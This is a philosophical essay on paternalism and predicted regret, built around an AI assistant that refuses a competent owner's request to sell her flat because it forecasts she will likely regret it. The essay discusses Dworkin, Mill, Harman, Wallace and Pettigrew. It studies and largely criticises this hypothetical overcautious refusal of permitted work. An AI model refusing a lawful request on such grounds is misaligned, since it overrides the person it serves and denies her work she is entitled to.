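# Overriding what people ask for because they are predicted to regret it or be bored by it

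## Paternalism, stated preferences and the argument for overriding them

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, because the person interfering thinks it will be good for her. In one variety, someone refuses a request for help because they predict that the person asking will regret what she asked for or find it boring. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to sell her flat to pay for a year of travel. The assistant could handle the sale, but it declines solely because it forecasts an 80% chance that she will regret it.

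A person's stated preference is what she says she wants now, whether or not it matches what she will want later. Overriding it means acting against it, or refusing to carry it out, for her own good. Suppose she asks to sell her flat and is predicted to regret it. Suppose also that she owns the flat outright, understands what a sale involves and has no one else living there, so the prediction is the only thing that counts against her request.

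### What makes an act paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who has written on the subject since the 1970s, gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing or omitting something, when:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, keep it from falling, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

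Condition 2 is weaker than "against Y's will" because it can be met without Y ever finding out. An assistant that quietly let the listing lapse would meet it, as would one that openly refused.

Dworkin wonders whether the "only" in condition 3 is too strict. A company might have its assistant refuse partly out of concern for the customer and partly out of fear that she would sue. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, suggests a counterfactual test, on which a policy is paternalistic only if its makers would still have adopted it without any non-paternalistic reasons. By this test, a company that would sell the flat if it faced no liability is not being paternalistic when it refuses, even if it cites the customer's likely regret.

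Condition 1 is most difficult when the supposed interference is a refusal, but it helps to know first what kind of paternalism the assistant would be practising.

### Soft and hard, weak and strong

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought it acceptable to seize him and turn him back because he "does not desire to fall into the river". In Dworkin's retelling, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, but would let him cross if he knows and means to die. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

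*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) quotes Mill's next sentence, which applies more directly to the flat. Mill held that when there is a danger of harm but no certainty of it, only the person herself can judge whether her motive is worth the risk. Others should warn her but not forcibly prevent her. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. An 80% chance of regret is a danger, not a certainty, so on Mill's terms the assistant may tell her the number but may not stop her. This leaves open whether declining to help her counts as stopping her.

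Voluntariness is also less clear-cut than the bridge example suggests. Jessica Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* summarises the conditions set by Joel Feinberg, the legal philosopher who worked out soft paternalism in most detail. A choice is fully voluntary if nobody coerces the chooser, she knows the relevant facts, her emotions are not disturbed, her reasoning is sound and she has thought the matter over. Few decisions meet all of these conditions, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and the soft paternalist has to pick a cut-off. If the cut-off is high enough, almost any sale of a home is open to interference. Richard Arneson, one of Feinberg's critics, points out that some people are impulsive by nature and dislike careful deliberation. A woman who decides in an afternoon to sell her home may therefore be acting fully in character.

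Weak and strong paternalism divide over ends. A weak paternalist will correct someone's means when they are likely to defeat her own ends, and so would force a seatbelt on a driver who really prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist will act against the ends themselves, and would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair. (Begon warns that some writers say "soft" where Dworkin says "weak".)

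The 80% figure alone does not settle whether the assistant's refusal is weak or strong paternalism. If the woman most wants to own a home when she gets back, and has not noticed how fast prices are rising, the refusal corrects her choice of means, which is weak paternalism. If she would rather travel than own a home, and the assistant refuses because it ranks the home higher, it is acting against her ends, which is strong paternalism. Past sellers might have regretted selling because they misread the housing market or because they came to care more about stability, and a forecasting model could produce the same percentage in either case.

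### Whose values condemn the choice?

Strong paternalism can judge a choice by the chooser's own values, though it sounds like the imposition of someone else's. Ben-Moshe calls paternalism external when it measures the chooser's judgement against a standard from outside her point of view, such as society's. It is internal when the standard is what she would judge under suitable conditions.

His example of external paternalism is a physician who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood despite the patient's refusal, because society thinks such beliefs are mistaken. His example of internal paternalism involves Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall. A few days after the accident, with full decision-making capacity, Mr. R. asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death,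 whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can appeal to values that Mr. R. has long lived by.

Ben-Moshe distinguishes a person's "true" self, her deepest settled values, from her "ideal" self, her present self with a fuller imagination or more coherent judgements. Evidence about the true self mostly comes from the past, as with Mr. R.'s remark to his wife, while evidence about the ideal self mostly comes from future judgements. A forecast of regret appears to be evidence of the second kind.

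Predicted regret is weaker evidence of what a person's ideal self would want than it looks, because a later self need not be an ideal one. A woman who sells her home might regret it because she now understands better what it is like to have no home to return to. She might also regret it because a bad winter has made her timid. Only the first kind of regret reflects what her ideal self would want, and Ben-Moshe concedes that nobody can be certain a person's future judgements will be more coherent.

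Ben-Moshe also considers the objection that someone might resent rule by her ideal self as much as rule by a stranger. He replies that internal paternalism is easiest to justify when she could come to accept the ideal self's authority by deliberating from the values she has now, without a non-rational conversion. The word "could" matters because anyone refusing her request can always claim that she would come round with a little more thought. Ben-Moshe sees this risk and says that if Mr. R. talks his situation through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his physicians should concede that this may be what he really wants. He offers no specific defence of internal paternalism beyond its possible benefit to autonomy, and allows that its risks may outweigh its benefits.

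Hausman thinks it is hopeless to base public policy on people's "true" preferences, because policy-makers could never discover them, though a close acquaintance might. An assistant that has handled someone's correspondence for years is more like the acquaintance than the policy-maker, which is one reason the internal case for overriding is worth considering here.

### Is a refusal paternalism at all?

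When the assistant declines, the woman still owns her flat and can ring an estate agent. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions, but only those that interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, and his examples show how unclear that can be. In one, a father who doubts his daughter's financial sense leaves money meant for her to another child, with instructions to spend it in her interests. She had no legal claim to the inheritance, so he does not seem to have interfered with her liberty or, on most conceptions, her autonomy. In another, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited his liberty. The woman with the flat arguably has a better complaint than the daughter, at least if she pays for a service whose whole purpose is to carry out her instructions.

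Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, dropped the liberty requirement in 2000. On her definition, which Hausman sets out in full, A acts paternalistically towards B when A substitutes her own judgement or agency for B's, regarding B's interests or other matters legitimately within B's control, because she considers hers superior in some respect. In Shiffrin's example, a woman declines to help a man put up shelves. If she declines because helping would be inconvenient, it is an ordinary refusal. If she declines because learning carpentry would be good for him and she does not trust him to learn without the push, she is acting paternalistically, though she has coerced no one. In Hausman's variant, one student refuses to help another with a maths problem for the sake of the other's education.

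The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects with an example in which he refuses to lend someone £50 because he fears it will be spent on heroin. He argues that Shiffrin cannot count the refusal as paternalistic, because the money is his and the matter therefore lies within his own sphere of control. Begon replies that Quong is using his control over the money to influence something within the other person's control, namely what that person does to his own body. The reply seems right, and it also applies to the assistant's case. The company may be entitled to give or withhold the assistant's labour, but withholding it because of the forecast is an attempt to govern what the woman does with her home.

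It is unclear whether software has a motive, though one could look instead at the motives of the people who wrote the refusal policy. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* avoids the question by arguing that paternalism is wrong because of what it expresses, not because of coercion or intention. On this view, paternalism expresses the idea that the actor knows better than the person acted upon, and is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. A refusal that cites an 80% chance of regret comes close to stating that idea outright, whether or not the software has a motive.

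So a refusal can be paternalistic without taking away any liberty. How much liberty it takes away depends on who else could do the job. If the assistant is one of many, the refusal is still insulting, but the person perhaps loses only an afternoon setting up another service. Mr. R., however, cannot reach the ventilator himself, and Ben-Moshe describes the intern's plan as limiting his liberty simply by not granting his request. When the only party able to act declines, the refusal affects the person as a prohibition would and needs as much justification. In an intermediate case, ten competing assistants that all run on the same forecasting model would give the woman the same answer, so being able to choose among them would help her very little.

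### Grounds that are not regret

A refuser who cites regret may have something else in mind, and three other grounds need keeping apart from it.

One ground for overriding a request is missing information. Perhaps the woman does not know that she will owe tax on the sale. The remedy is to tell her, and a pause while she takes it in is soft paternalism at most. Quong does not count it as paternalism at all when she is not to blame for the gap, since acting on it does not imply a low opinion of her reasoning. She should also be told the forecast, since that is information too. But once she has understood it and repeated her request, missing information is no longer a reason to override her.

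Incapacity is another ground for overriding a request. If someone is delirious or manic, their request may not be voluntary, and soft paternalism covers the case. The danger is inferring incapacity from the choice itself. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, observes that people often justify interfering by a hunch that the person cannot be competent, since a competent person would not decide anything so foolish. Begon similarly worries that the threshold for competence may reflect an existing mistrust of certain groups or choices. A forecast of regret is not evidence of incapacity, because competent people often regret their choices.

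On the usual definitions, refusing a request to prevent harm to others is not paternalism. The assistant could refuse for the sake of the woman's elderly father, for example, if he lived in the flat. Shiffrin disagrees here too. She counts it as paternalism when a park ranger stops a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if it went wrong. Begon reports that few share this intuition.

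With these grounds set aside, what remains is a competent, informed adult whose choice mainly affects herself. Overriding her is hard paternalism.

### The argument for overriding

The case for the assistant's refusal needs four premises:

1. The forecast is accurate.
2. The later attitude, here regret, counts against the choice.
3. Someone else may act on that against the person's present will.
4. Nothing less intrusive than refusal would do.

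If all four hold, the assistant may decline to sell.

Premise 1 does not require certainty. If a forecast of an 80% chance of regret is accurate, about eighty of a hundred such women would regret selling and twenty would not, but a general policy of refusal would deny all hundred what they asked for. A forecast about one option is also not enough. Hausman requires a would-be paternalist to know that a better choice is available, and a forecast of regret after selling does not show how the woman would feel after a year in the flat she wanted to leave.

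Premise 2 depends on what sort of regret is coming, since people can wish that things had gone otherwise without thinking they chose wrongly.

Most of the philosophical objections are to premise 3. Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, though Begon finds that even anti-paternalist writers now claim only that paternalism is presumptively wrong, which leaves room for exceptions. Davies proposes one for people whose values will change significantly, which he calls evaluative shift, and argues that three central objections to paternalism need rethinking in such cases.

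Premise 4 fails if a warning or a fortnight's delay would serve as well.

Better prediction strengthens premise 1 but adds very little support for the others. An assistant whose predictions were right 99% of the time would still have to show that the woman's regret would mean she had chosen badly, that the assistant was entitled to overrule her for that reason, and that telling her about the prediction would not have been enough.

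## What later regret shows about a choice

Suppose the assistant's forecast is right, and a year after selling her flat, the woman regrets it. Her regret may be about how things turned out, how she made the decision, or what she cared about at the time, and only some of these kinds of regret count against the sale.

### What a seller might regret

Suppose she checked prices before selling the flat, worked out that she could afford to buy again, and knowingly accepted some risk. While she is abroad, prices jump by a fifth after an unexpected change in the law, and she wishes she had kept the flat. Her regret is good evidence that the sale turned out badly for her, but almost no evidence that she was wrong to sell, because the risk she took was reasonable.

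A forecast of this regret is more useful to her before she decides, because it is partly a forecast of the odds. If she thinks one seller in five ends up priced out and the true figure is four in five, she can use the forecast to correct her mistake. But a high chance of regret does not make a gamble a bad one. Someone who pays £100 for a one-in-five chance of £1,000 will wish four times out of five that she had kept her money, yet on average she comes out £100 ahead. An assistant that counts how many sellers regret their choice, but not how much each gained or lost, cannot tell whether selling the flat is also a good bet despite the likely regret.

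She might instead have sold without checking what it would cost to buy again, though a short search would have shown the price. Her regret would then be about having decided badly, and would be evidence that she did. The philosopher Paddy McQueen thinks only this sort of regret is fitting. As Lewis (2025) explains in *Regret*, a review of McQueen's book of the same name, McQueen holds that a person makes a mistake when she fails to act as she was justified in acting, given the values she endorsed on reflection and the information she could fairly easily have had. On his view, sadness or dismay may be fitting after an unforeseeable bad outcome, but regret is not.

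McQueen uses this account against people who oppose voluntary sterilisation, abortion or gender-confirming treatment on the grounds of likely regret. He thinks those who choose such procedures generally have the relevant values and enough evidence, in which case they are not making a mistake, whatever they feel afterwards. Lewis finds these arguments largely convincing. But McQueen's definition of regret is narrower than ordinary usage. People who were merely unlucky often say they regret what they did, and a model that learns from what people say will count them as regretting it.

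In a third version of the story, she sold carefully, prices held, and the year went as she had hoped. But she came to believe that a good life means staying settled among the same few people, and she now finds her old wish to travel shallow. Davies calls this an evaluative shift. Her regret is evidence that the sale was bad by her new values, but those values are not sounder merely because they came later.

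Predicted regret might also count against the sale simply because it is unpleasant. Moller (2011), in *Anticipated Emotions and Emotional Valence*, argues that the mere fact that we will feel regret, guilt or pride afterwards gives us little or no reason to act. If so, predicted regret matters mainly as evidence about the choice. Even someone who thinks the unpleasantness matters more has to weigh it against a year of travel that she may enjoy.

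### Harman's argument about being glad later

People often justify a choice by predicting that they will be glad they made it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) starts with Harman deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She concludes that she should work because she will be glad tomorrow if she does. A fourteen-year-old could argue that she should conceive a child now because she will love the child and be glad she conceived. The parents of a deaf baby could argue that they should refuse a cochlear implant because they will love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad they refused. Harman thinks the first argument is good and the other two are bad, although all three have the same form.

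One possible explanation is that the later gladness is itself unreasonable, as it would be if a drug made someone pleased with terrible choices. Harman rules this out for the young mother. The mother may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer a world that contains her child. The argument therefore has to fail somewhere else. Slightly condensed, Harman's reconstruction runs:

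1. I will later be glad that I made this choice, and my gladness will be reasonable and free of misleading evidence.
2. If I will later reasonably prefer something, and will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what is valuable, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman calls step 2 Reflection for Desires. It is appealing because it resembles a principle about beliefs, that a person should defer to what she will reasonably believe later, as she would to an expert. Harman thinks the comparison fails because the aim of belief is always truth, which stays the same, while what a person can reasonably prefer changes with whom she loves. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child. At fourteen she does not yet love the child, so she lacks that basis for preferring to conceive. Step 1 is true of her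 and step 3 is false, so step 2 must be false.

The deafness case is more contentious, because Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear, and she acknowledges that her view of what the parents should prefer is controversial. The teenager's case alone is enough to refute step 2.

A simpler diagnosis would be that the girl will be glad whichever way she chooses, since if she waits she will love the child she has later, so her gladness cannot favour either option. Harman replies that when people expect to be glad either way, they usually infer that both options are reasonable, and for a fourteen-year-old they are not both reasonable. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice does not help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would love the fifth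 child, and would be far more glad to have had it than she would ever be to have prudently stopped at four.

Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was the better one. If she works on her paper tonight, the facts that will make her glad tomorrow are the same facts that make working the better choice. Later gladness is not a reliable sign when it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone, or when a person would be glad only because she could not identify with whoever she would otherwise have become.

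Harman holds that the gladness is a sign that the choice was right but does not make it right. She notes that this conflicts with the theory that well-being consists in satisfied desires. Someone who held that theory would presumably count later regret as part of what made the sale bad, not just as a sign that it was bad.

### Does the argument carry over to regret?

If Reflection for Desires were true, a reliable forecast of reasonable regret would be enough to show that the woman should prefer to keep her flat. Without that principle, the assistant has to explain why this particular regret would show that her choice was a mistake.

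Harman's cases do not themselves show that regret misleads in the way gladness does. A choice can create attachments that make people glad they made it. A young mother's love for her child, for example, gives her a reason to be glad she conceived, and nothing comparable pushes her towards regret. If she regrets conceiving despite that love, her regret is better evidence of a mistake than her gladness would have been of a good decision.

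Harman considers the principle that someone should do a thing if she will reasonably be glad if she does it and will reasonably regret it if she does not. The young mother is not a counterexample, because she would be glad either way. A counterexample would need what Harman calls a reasonable aversion, which makes it reasonable to wish one had not done what was in fact best. Harman considers someone who submits to torture to save her child's life, but doubts that such a person could reasonably regret it. She leaves open whether reasonable aversions exist.

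Harman's discussion of time seems to supply one. She borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a patient can have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. Choosing on Thursday, the patient should pick Sunday. But on Sunday morning, before the operation, the patient would rather have had the more painful one the day before. Harman defends this preference as reasonable. If Harman is right, then at least until the operation is over, the patient reasonably wishes she had chosen Saturday, even though Sunday was the better choice.

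Everyday regrets can have the same structure. Holroyd's *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done* describes someone who eats a delicious dinner knowing it will leave her extremely full, then regrets it when the pleasure is over and she is still uncomfortable. The woman returning from her travels may be in the same position, since her year away is over but she has rent to pay every month. If she discounts past pleasures as the patient discounts past pain, her regret will reflect the burden of the rent more than her enjoyment of the year.

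Later regret also doesn't always show that a reasonable choice was a mistake, even if a better one was available. If a settled life and a wandering one are both reasonable things to want, and the woman sells her flat for one but later prefers the other, her choice and her regret can both be reasonable. Harman gives an example in which someone expects to be glad of a choice instead. She likes challenging authority, but knows that joining the Army Reserves would make her respect it and be glad she had joined. Harman denies that this is a good argument for enlisting. If service would instead make her a pacifist who regretted enlisting, that prediction alone would not show that she was wrong to enlist either.

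Setiya's *Retrospection* (2016) argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. This may explain some of these cases. After the sale, the woman knows exactly which neighbours she has lost and how damp her rented room is, but she knows only in outline what would have gone wrong if she had stayed. On Setiya's view, her regret could be rational even if staying would have been no better overall.

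### Wallace on attachment

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives a general account of how people look back on the past in *The View from Here* (2013). *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace, 2016) defines all-in regret as unease about something past, together with a settled preference that it had been otherwise. Someone who feels this regret is committed to changing the past if she could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, that the thing had not been otherwise, and nobody can hold both attitudes towards the same thing at once.

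All-in regret, which means wishing on balance that one had chosen differently, is much stronger than having regrets. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, describes the weaker attitude as a pained awareness that something about a choice was unfortunate, which a person can feel without all-in regret. For example, someone who sold her home may miss the balcony but still be willing to make the same sale again. She has regrets but not all-in regret, and an assistant would be wrong to treat her as if she wished she hadn't sold.

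Wallace thinks that affirming something commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for it, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. The young mother affirms her child's existence, and the child would not exist if she had not decided to conceive, so she is committed to affirming that decision. In his view, she cannot regret it all things considered, even though she should not have made it. Wallace is arguing against Bernard Williams, who imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, abandoning his family to work in Tahiti. Wallace reads Williams as holding that if the painter succeeds and cannot regret leaving, his success justifies what he did. Wallace denies that being unable to regret a decision can justify it.

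Thomas Nagel relays a clearer example in his London Review of Books review of *The View from Here* (2014). A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes with no survivors. You cannot regret that he let you down, but he still should have kept his promise. Jones (2017) adds in *Regret and Affirmation* that if later events could justify a decision, people might be justified in choices that deserved rational criticism when they made them.

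If Wallace is right, a low rate of regret does little to show that a choice was justified. Suppose the assistant finds that 80% of sellers regret selling and only 5% of owners regret staying. Some of that gap may arise because owners who stay become attached to friends they make in the building, and so cannot wish they had left, just as the mother cannot wish she had waited. Their contentment would then come partly from having stayed, so it would be poor evidence of what they missed.

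Critics mostly object to how far back the affirmation dynamic reaches. Wallace thinks that loving someone may commit us to affirming the wars without which their ancestors would never have met. He also thinks that comfortable careers commit people to affirming the unjust social conditions behind them, and he accepts the resulting "modest form of nihilism". Jones observes that, on this view, she would have to affirm the Irish potato famine. She argues that love gives her reason to take joy in someone's existence, but that nobody could accuse her of loving him too little for condemning the events that led to it. Nagel proposes a statute of limitations on how far back affirmation extends. The reviewer of *The View from Here* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds the dynamic under-defended and complains that Wallace's Gauguin seems to face two overall verdicts that demand opposite attitudes.

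Wallace concedes that he has no argument against someone who affirms the people she loves but is neutral about, or even regrets, what brought them into existence. He only finds that outlook unrealistic for human beings. If people can hold it, a mother can love her child and still regret the decision to conceive. Attachment would then make regret less likely without ruling it out, so "no regrets" would be somewhat better evidence of a good choice than Wallace allows.

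Nagel also describes a man whose true love dies or marries someone else. He marries another woman and builds his life around her and their children. He values that life but may always wish he had married his true love. His wish doesn't show that he made a mistake, because marrying his true love was never up to him.

### Evidence from people who chose the same way

The assistant can reply that eight in ten people who sold in similar circumstances say they regret it, which seems worth knowing whatever explains their regret.

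Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) gives this reply some support. It responds to L. A. Paul, who argues that people cannot rationally choose some experiences by imagining what they would be like. Harman describes a box that many people have opened. Each reports a horrible experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and each seems less happy from then on. Someone who doesn't know what is inside still has good reason to leave the box shut. If selling her home is like opening the box, the woman should hesitate even if she cannot picture what the others went through.

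The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who opened the box not only report regret but also seem to have lives that got worse in a lasting way, as anyone who knows them can see. A record of which sellers said they regretted selling contains no such evidence. Harman also mentions that such answers could be distorted, since people have lived only one of the two lives they are comparing. They may belittle the life they missed to feel better about missing it, or they may idealize it, which would raise reported regret.

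Harman's main worry is that attachment may lead a mother from "I'm glad I had my son" to "my life is better than it would have been without him", which does not follow. Harman suggests asking people for their reasons. If a mother's main reason is that she would otherwise not have this child, there is reason to doubt her judgment that her life is better. If she has considered what she gained and lost by becoming a parent and what a childless life would have offered, her attachment is no reason to distrust her judgment.

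The same questions would help with regretful sellers. One might say that prices rose sharply the month after he sold, and another that she no longer understands why she wanted to go. A third might say that banks refused him a mortgage because he had earned nothing for a year, and that he would have rented out the flat instead of selling it if he had known. The third answer is the most useful to the woman, because it describes a consequence she can check now and would care about now.

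It also matters how similar the sellers were to the woman. Harman imagines Cecile, who cannot picture being a parent but is told by a trusted adviser that most people with her personality and in her situation have richer lives for having had children. Harman thinks Cecile can come to know this from being told, and can rationally act on it. The regrets of sellers who were in debt, or who never much wanted to travel, would be much weaker evidence for the woman. Cecile also hears the evidence and makes the decision herself.

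### When predicted regret is evidence of a mistake

Harman's explanation of when gladness is a good sign suggests a test for regret. Predicted regret is evidence of a mistake when whatever would cause it already counts against the choice. For the sale of the flat, that comes to five conditions:

1. The woman would wish on balance that she had not sold, and would go on wishing it. Missing the balcony is not enough.
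2. Her regret would rest on something she could take into account now, such as the difficulty of getting another mortgage, and not on a passing low mood or a surprise that nobody could foresee.
3. It would reflect values she already holds, or there would be some reason, besides their coming later, to think her new values sounder.
4. She would not regret keeping the flat just as much, and any contentment with keeping it would not come merely from attachments she formed by staying.
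5. What she stands to lose, weighted by how likely she is to lose it, would outweigh what she stands to gain.

Suppose the sellers behind the 80% figure were much like her and are still glad they travelled, but say they should have let their flats because buying again proved so hard. Their regret would be strong evidence that selling is a mistake for her, and would suggest letting her flat to pay for the trip instead. If they regret selling because they stopped caring about travel, their regret is evidence that her own values may change, but not that she is wrong to act on the values she has now.

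## How present and future preferences can be weighed

The woman who wants to sell her flat and travel now may fully accept the forecast that in two years she will care more about having a settled home. Before asking what anyone else may do about that, we need to know how much her later preferences should matter to her own decision today.

In most decisions, a person can combine what she believes with what she values and pick the option that comes out best. But Bricker pointed out in *Prudence* (1980) that a person's ideas of the good at different times may conflict radically, and then it is unclear which values she should use.

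Changing beliefs are easier to deal with than changing values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares the woman to someone deciding on behalf of a group. Nobody in the group can complain if that person relies on her own best-informed beliefs, because they all want true beliefs, but the others can complain that she has ignored their values if she relies only on her own.

### Do only present desires count?

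On the simplest view, known as Humeanism, the woman should consult only the desires she has now. Maslen (2002) defends this view in *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it fulfils a desire she currently has, or is a means to fulfilling one. Humeans can still explain why people save for old age, since most people already want to be comfortable when they are old. Likewise, if the woman now wants to have a home in two years, she has a reason to keep the flat. If she doesn't, the fact that she will want one later gives her no reason to keep it.

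In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) gives an example that makes it attractive to think that people's future preferences don't always give them reasons to act now. He imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't appeal to him now. It would be odd if he had to spend time and effort today on making his future self wealthy.

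Thomas Nagel attacked Humeanism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) with the example of someone who wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but will no longer want it by then. On the Humean view, she has a reason to get the persimmon, which Nagel thought clearly irrational. Humeans cannot avoid this result by ignoring all present desires about the future, because they need those desires to explain saving for old age. Maslen replies that Humeanism, correctly understood, can account for both cases.

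One way to separate them is to ask whether a desire is conditional on its own persistence. Bykvist (2007) takes this distinction from Derek Parfit in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Someone who wants a persimmon tomorrow usually wants it only if she will still feel like eating it. Ideals are not conditional in this way. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest in the future even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then. The woman's wish to travel could be of either kind. She may want to travel only for as long as she enjoys it, or she may think that a life spent in one town is wasted, even if she later stops thinking so.

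Satisfying even an unconditional desire may not benefit a person who no longer has it. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who longs at twenty-one to live in Japan but has lost all interest by thirty, when his company posts him there for two years. Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary. If so, it matters a great deal when the woman's desire changes. She would benefit from the trip because she would still want to travel when she took it, but she might not if she put it off for five years.

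Humeanism is hardest to accept when a choice risks future pain. Shemmer describes a young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled and curse his younger self for the rest of his life, but he doesn't care about that now. Parfit argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, whether or not they currently care about it. Some Humeans deny this, so they must say that the hiker's future pain gives him no reason to be careful.

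### Equal weight for every time

Nagel concluded that reasons are timeless. If the woman will have a reason in two years to want a home, she already has a reason to make sure she will have one. In his view, someone who ignores such reasons fails to see the present as just one time among others in their life.

David Sobel, a philosopher who thinks that all reasons come from desires, reaches a similar conclusion. As Shemmer describes Sobel's principle, if someone will later have a reason to get something, she now has a reason to help bring it about. Sobel compares this to the principle that people have reason to take the means to their ends. Neither principle adds new concerns, and both help people serve the concerns they have or will have. He adds that a person lasts through time, so her later concerns are as much hers as her present ones.

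Shemmer objects that this doesn't follow. His birthday in ten years will be his birthday, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. The argument also seems to count past desires. If he wanted two years ago to dig a ditch to protect his house from floods, and a hurricane has since destroyed the house, he has no reason to dig now. Sobel can exclude some past desires by counting only desires about the time at which a person has them. That would exclude a boy's wish to be a fireman when he grows up, but it would also exclude a desire this morning to go dancing tonight and the woman's wish to travel next spring.

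Shemmer himself thinks future reasons matter now in some cases but not others, partly because people are often wrong about what they currently care about. They can therefore have good reason to keep a stable policy towards the future instead of following what they seem to care about at the moment. The hiker, for example, may be mistaken in thinking he doesn't mind whether he can walk at fifty.

### Parfit's young Russian nobleman

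In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to, because he would regard the man begging as only a corrupted later self.

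If the only desires that count are those he has at the time, he is right to sign. But if his ideals do fade, he will be equally right in middle age to try every way of getting out of it. Humeans can accept this, though it means that a man can act rationally all his life and still spend much of it undoing what he did earlier.

Giving present and future preferences equal weight leads to the opposite conclusion. If he expects to hold his socialist ideals for five more years and conservative ones for forty, the conservative years will outweigh the socialist ones, and he should not sign. It is hard to accept that he should help defeat his deepest convictions merely because he will hold others for longer.

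The case involves more than his own good, since the peasants have a stake in the land. In Pettigrew's more modest version, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to charity, knowing that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. That choice also affects other people. In the woman's case, only her own life is at issue, so she can't defend her present wishes by pointing to benefits for others.

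The hiker will later be in pain, which is bad for him whatever his ideals are, so a rule that ignores future desires seems mistaken in his case. The nobleman will later want something that his younger self thinks wrong, so a rule that gives equal weight to desires at every time seems mistaken in his. The woman's case has both features, because she would later have to put up with a damp rented room and would also have different ideas about how to live.

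### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's proposal allows the weight to vary. He treats a person as if she were a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with her present self deciding for all of them. She lists the ways things could go after each option and scores each one by the values she has, or would have, at each time. She then gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the average. If she is unsure how things will go, she multiplies each average by how likely she now thinks that outcome is, and adds up the results. The option with the highest total is the one she should choose. In symbols, the value of option *a* is

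V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × Σᵢ αᵢUᵢ(s),

where *s* is a way things could go, Uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time *i*, and αᵢ is that self's weight.

For the flat, imagine that she gives past selves no weight and that the scores are these:

| | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | 10 | 2 |
| Keeping | 4 | 7 |

Let *w* be the weight given to her present self, so her later self gets 1 − *w*. Selling scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 8*w*. Keeping scores 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 3*w*. Selling scores higher when 11*w* > 5, so she should sell only if her present self gets more than 5/11 of the weight, or about 45%.

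This calculation treats the later score of 2 as certain. If there is an 80% chance that she will score selling at 2 and a 20% chance that she will still love having sold and score it at 9, her expected later score is 3.4. The threshold then falls to 3/8, or 37.5%. The uncertainty makes selling easier to justify, even though she is still much more likely to regret it than not.

Giving each self equal weight also requires deciding how many later selves to count. With one later self, the present and later selves each get half the weight, and selling wins by 6 to 5.5. If she counts two later selves, one at two years and one at ten, and both have the scores in the table, her present self gets only a third, and keeping wins by 6 to about 4.7.

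Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few constraints on the weights, but he suggests some things to consider, all based on Parfit's idea that we should care more about selves with whom we are more closely connected. Two selves may be connected because one made sacrifices that benefit the other, or because they share memories, beliefs or values. If shared values are the measure, a forecast that the woman's values will change dramatically gives her a reason to put less weight on her later self. So if she will regret the sale because her values have changed, the larger the change, the less she may have to defer to her later self.

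Giving weight to past preferences is more controversial. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. In his example, Blandine sacrificed time with her friends for years to become a musician, then lost interest. Two weeks later she had to choose between joining a band and studying physics. She owed her university place partly to those sacrifices, and Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight.

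The woman could also give weight to her past preferences if she went without holidays for ten years to buy the flat. Suppose her past self scores selling at 1 and keeping at 9. If she ignores the past and gives five-eighths of the weight to the present and three-eighths to the future, selling scores 7 and keeping scores about 5.1. If she gives a fifth of the weight to the past and splits the rest between present and future in the same proportion as before, keeping scores 5.9 and selling scores 5.8.

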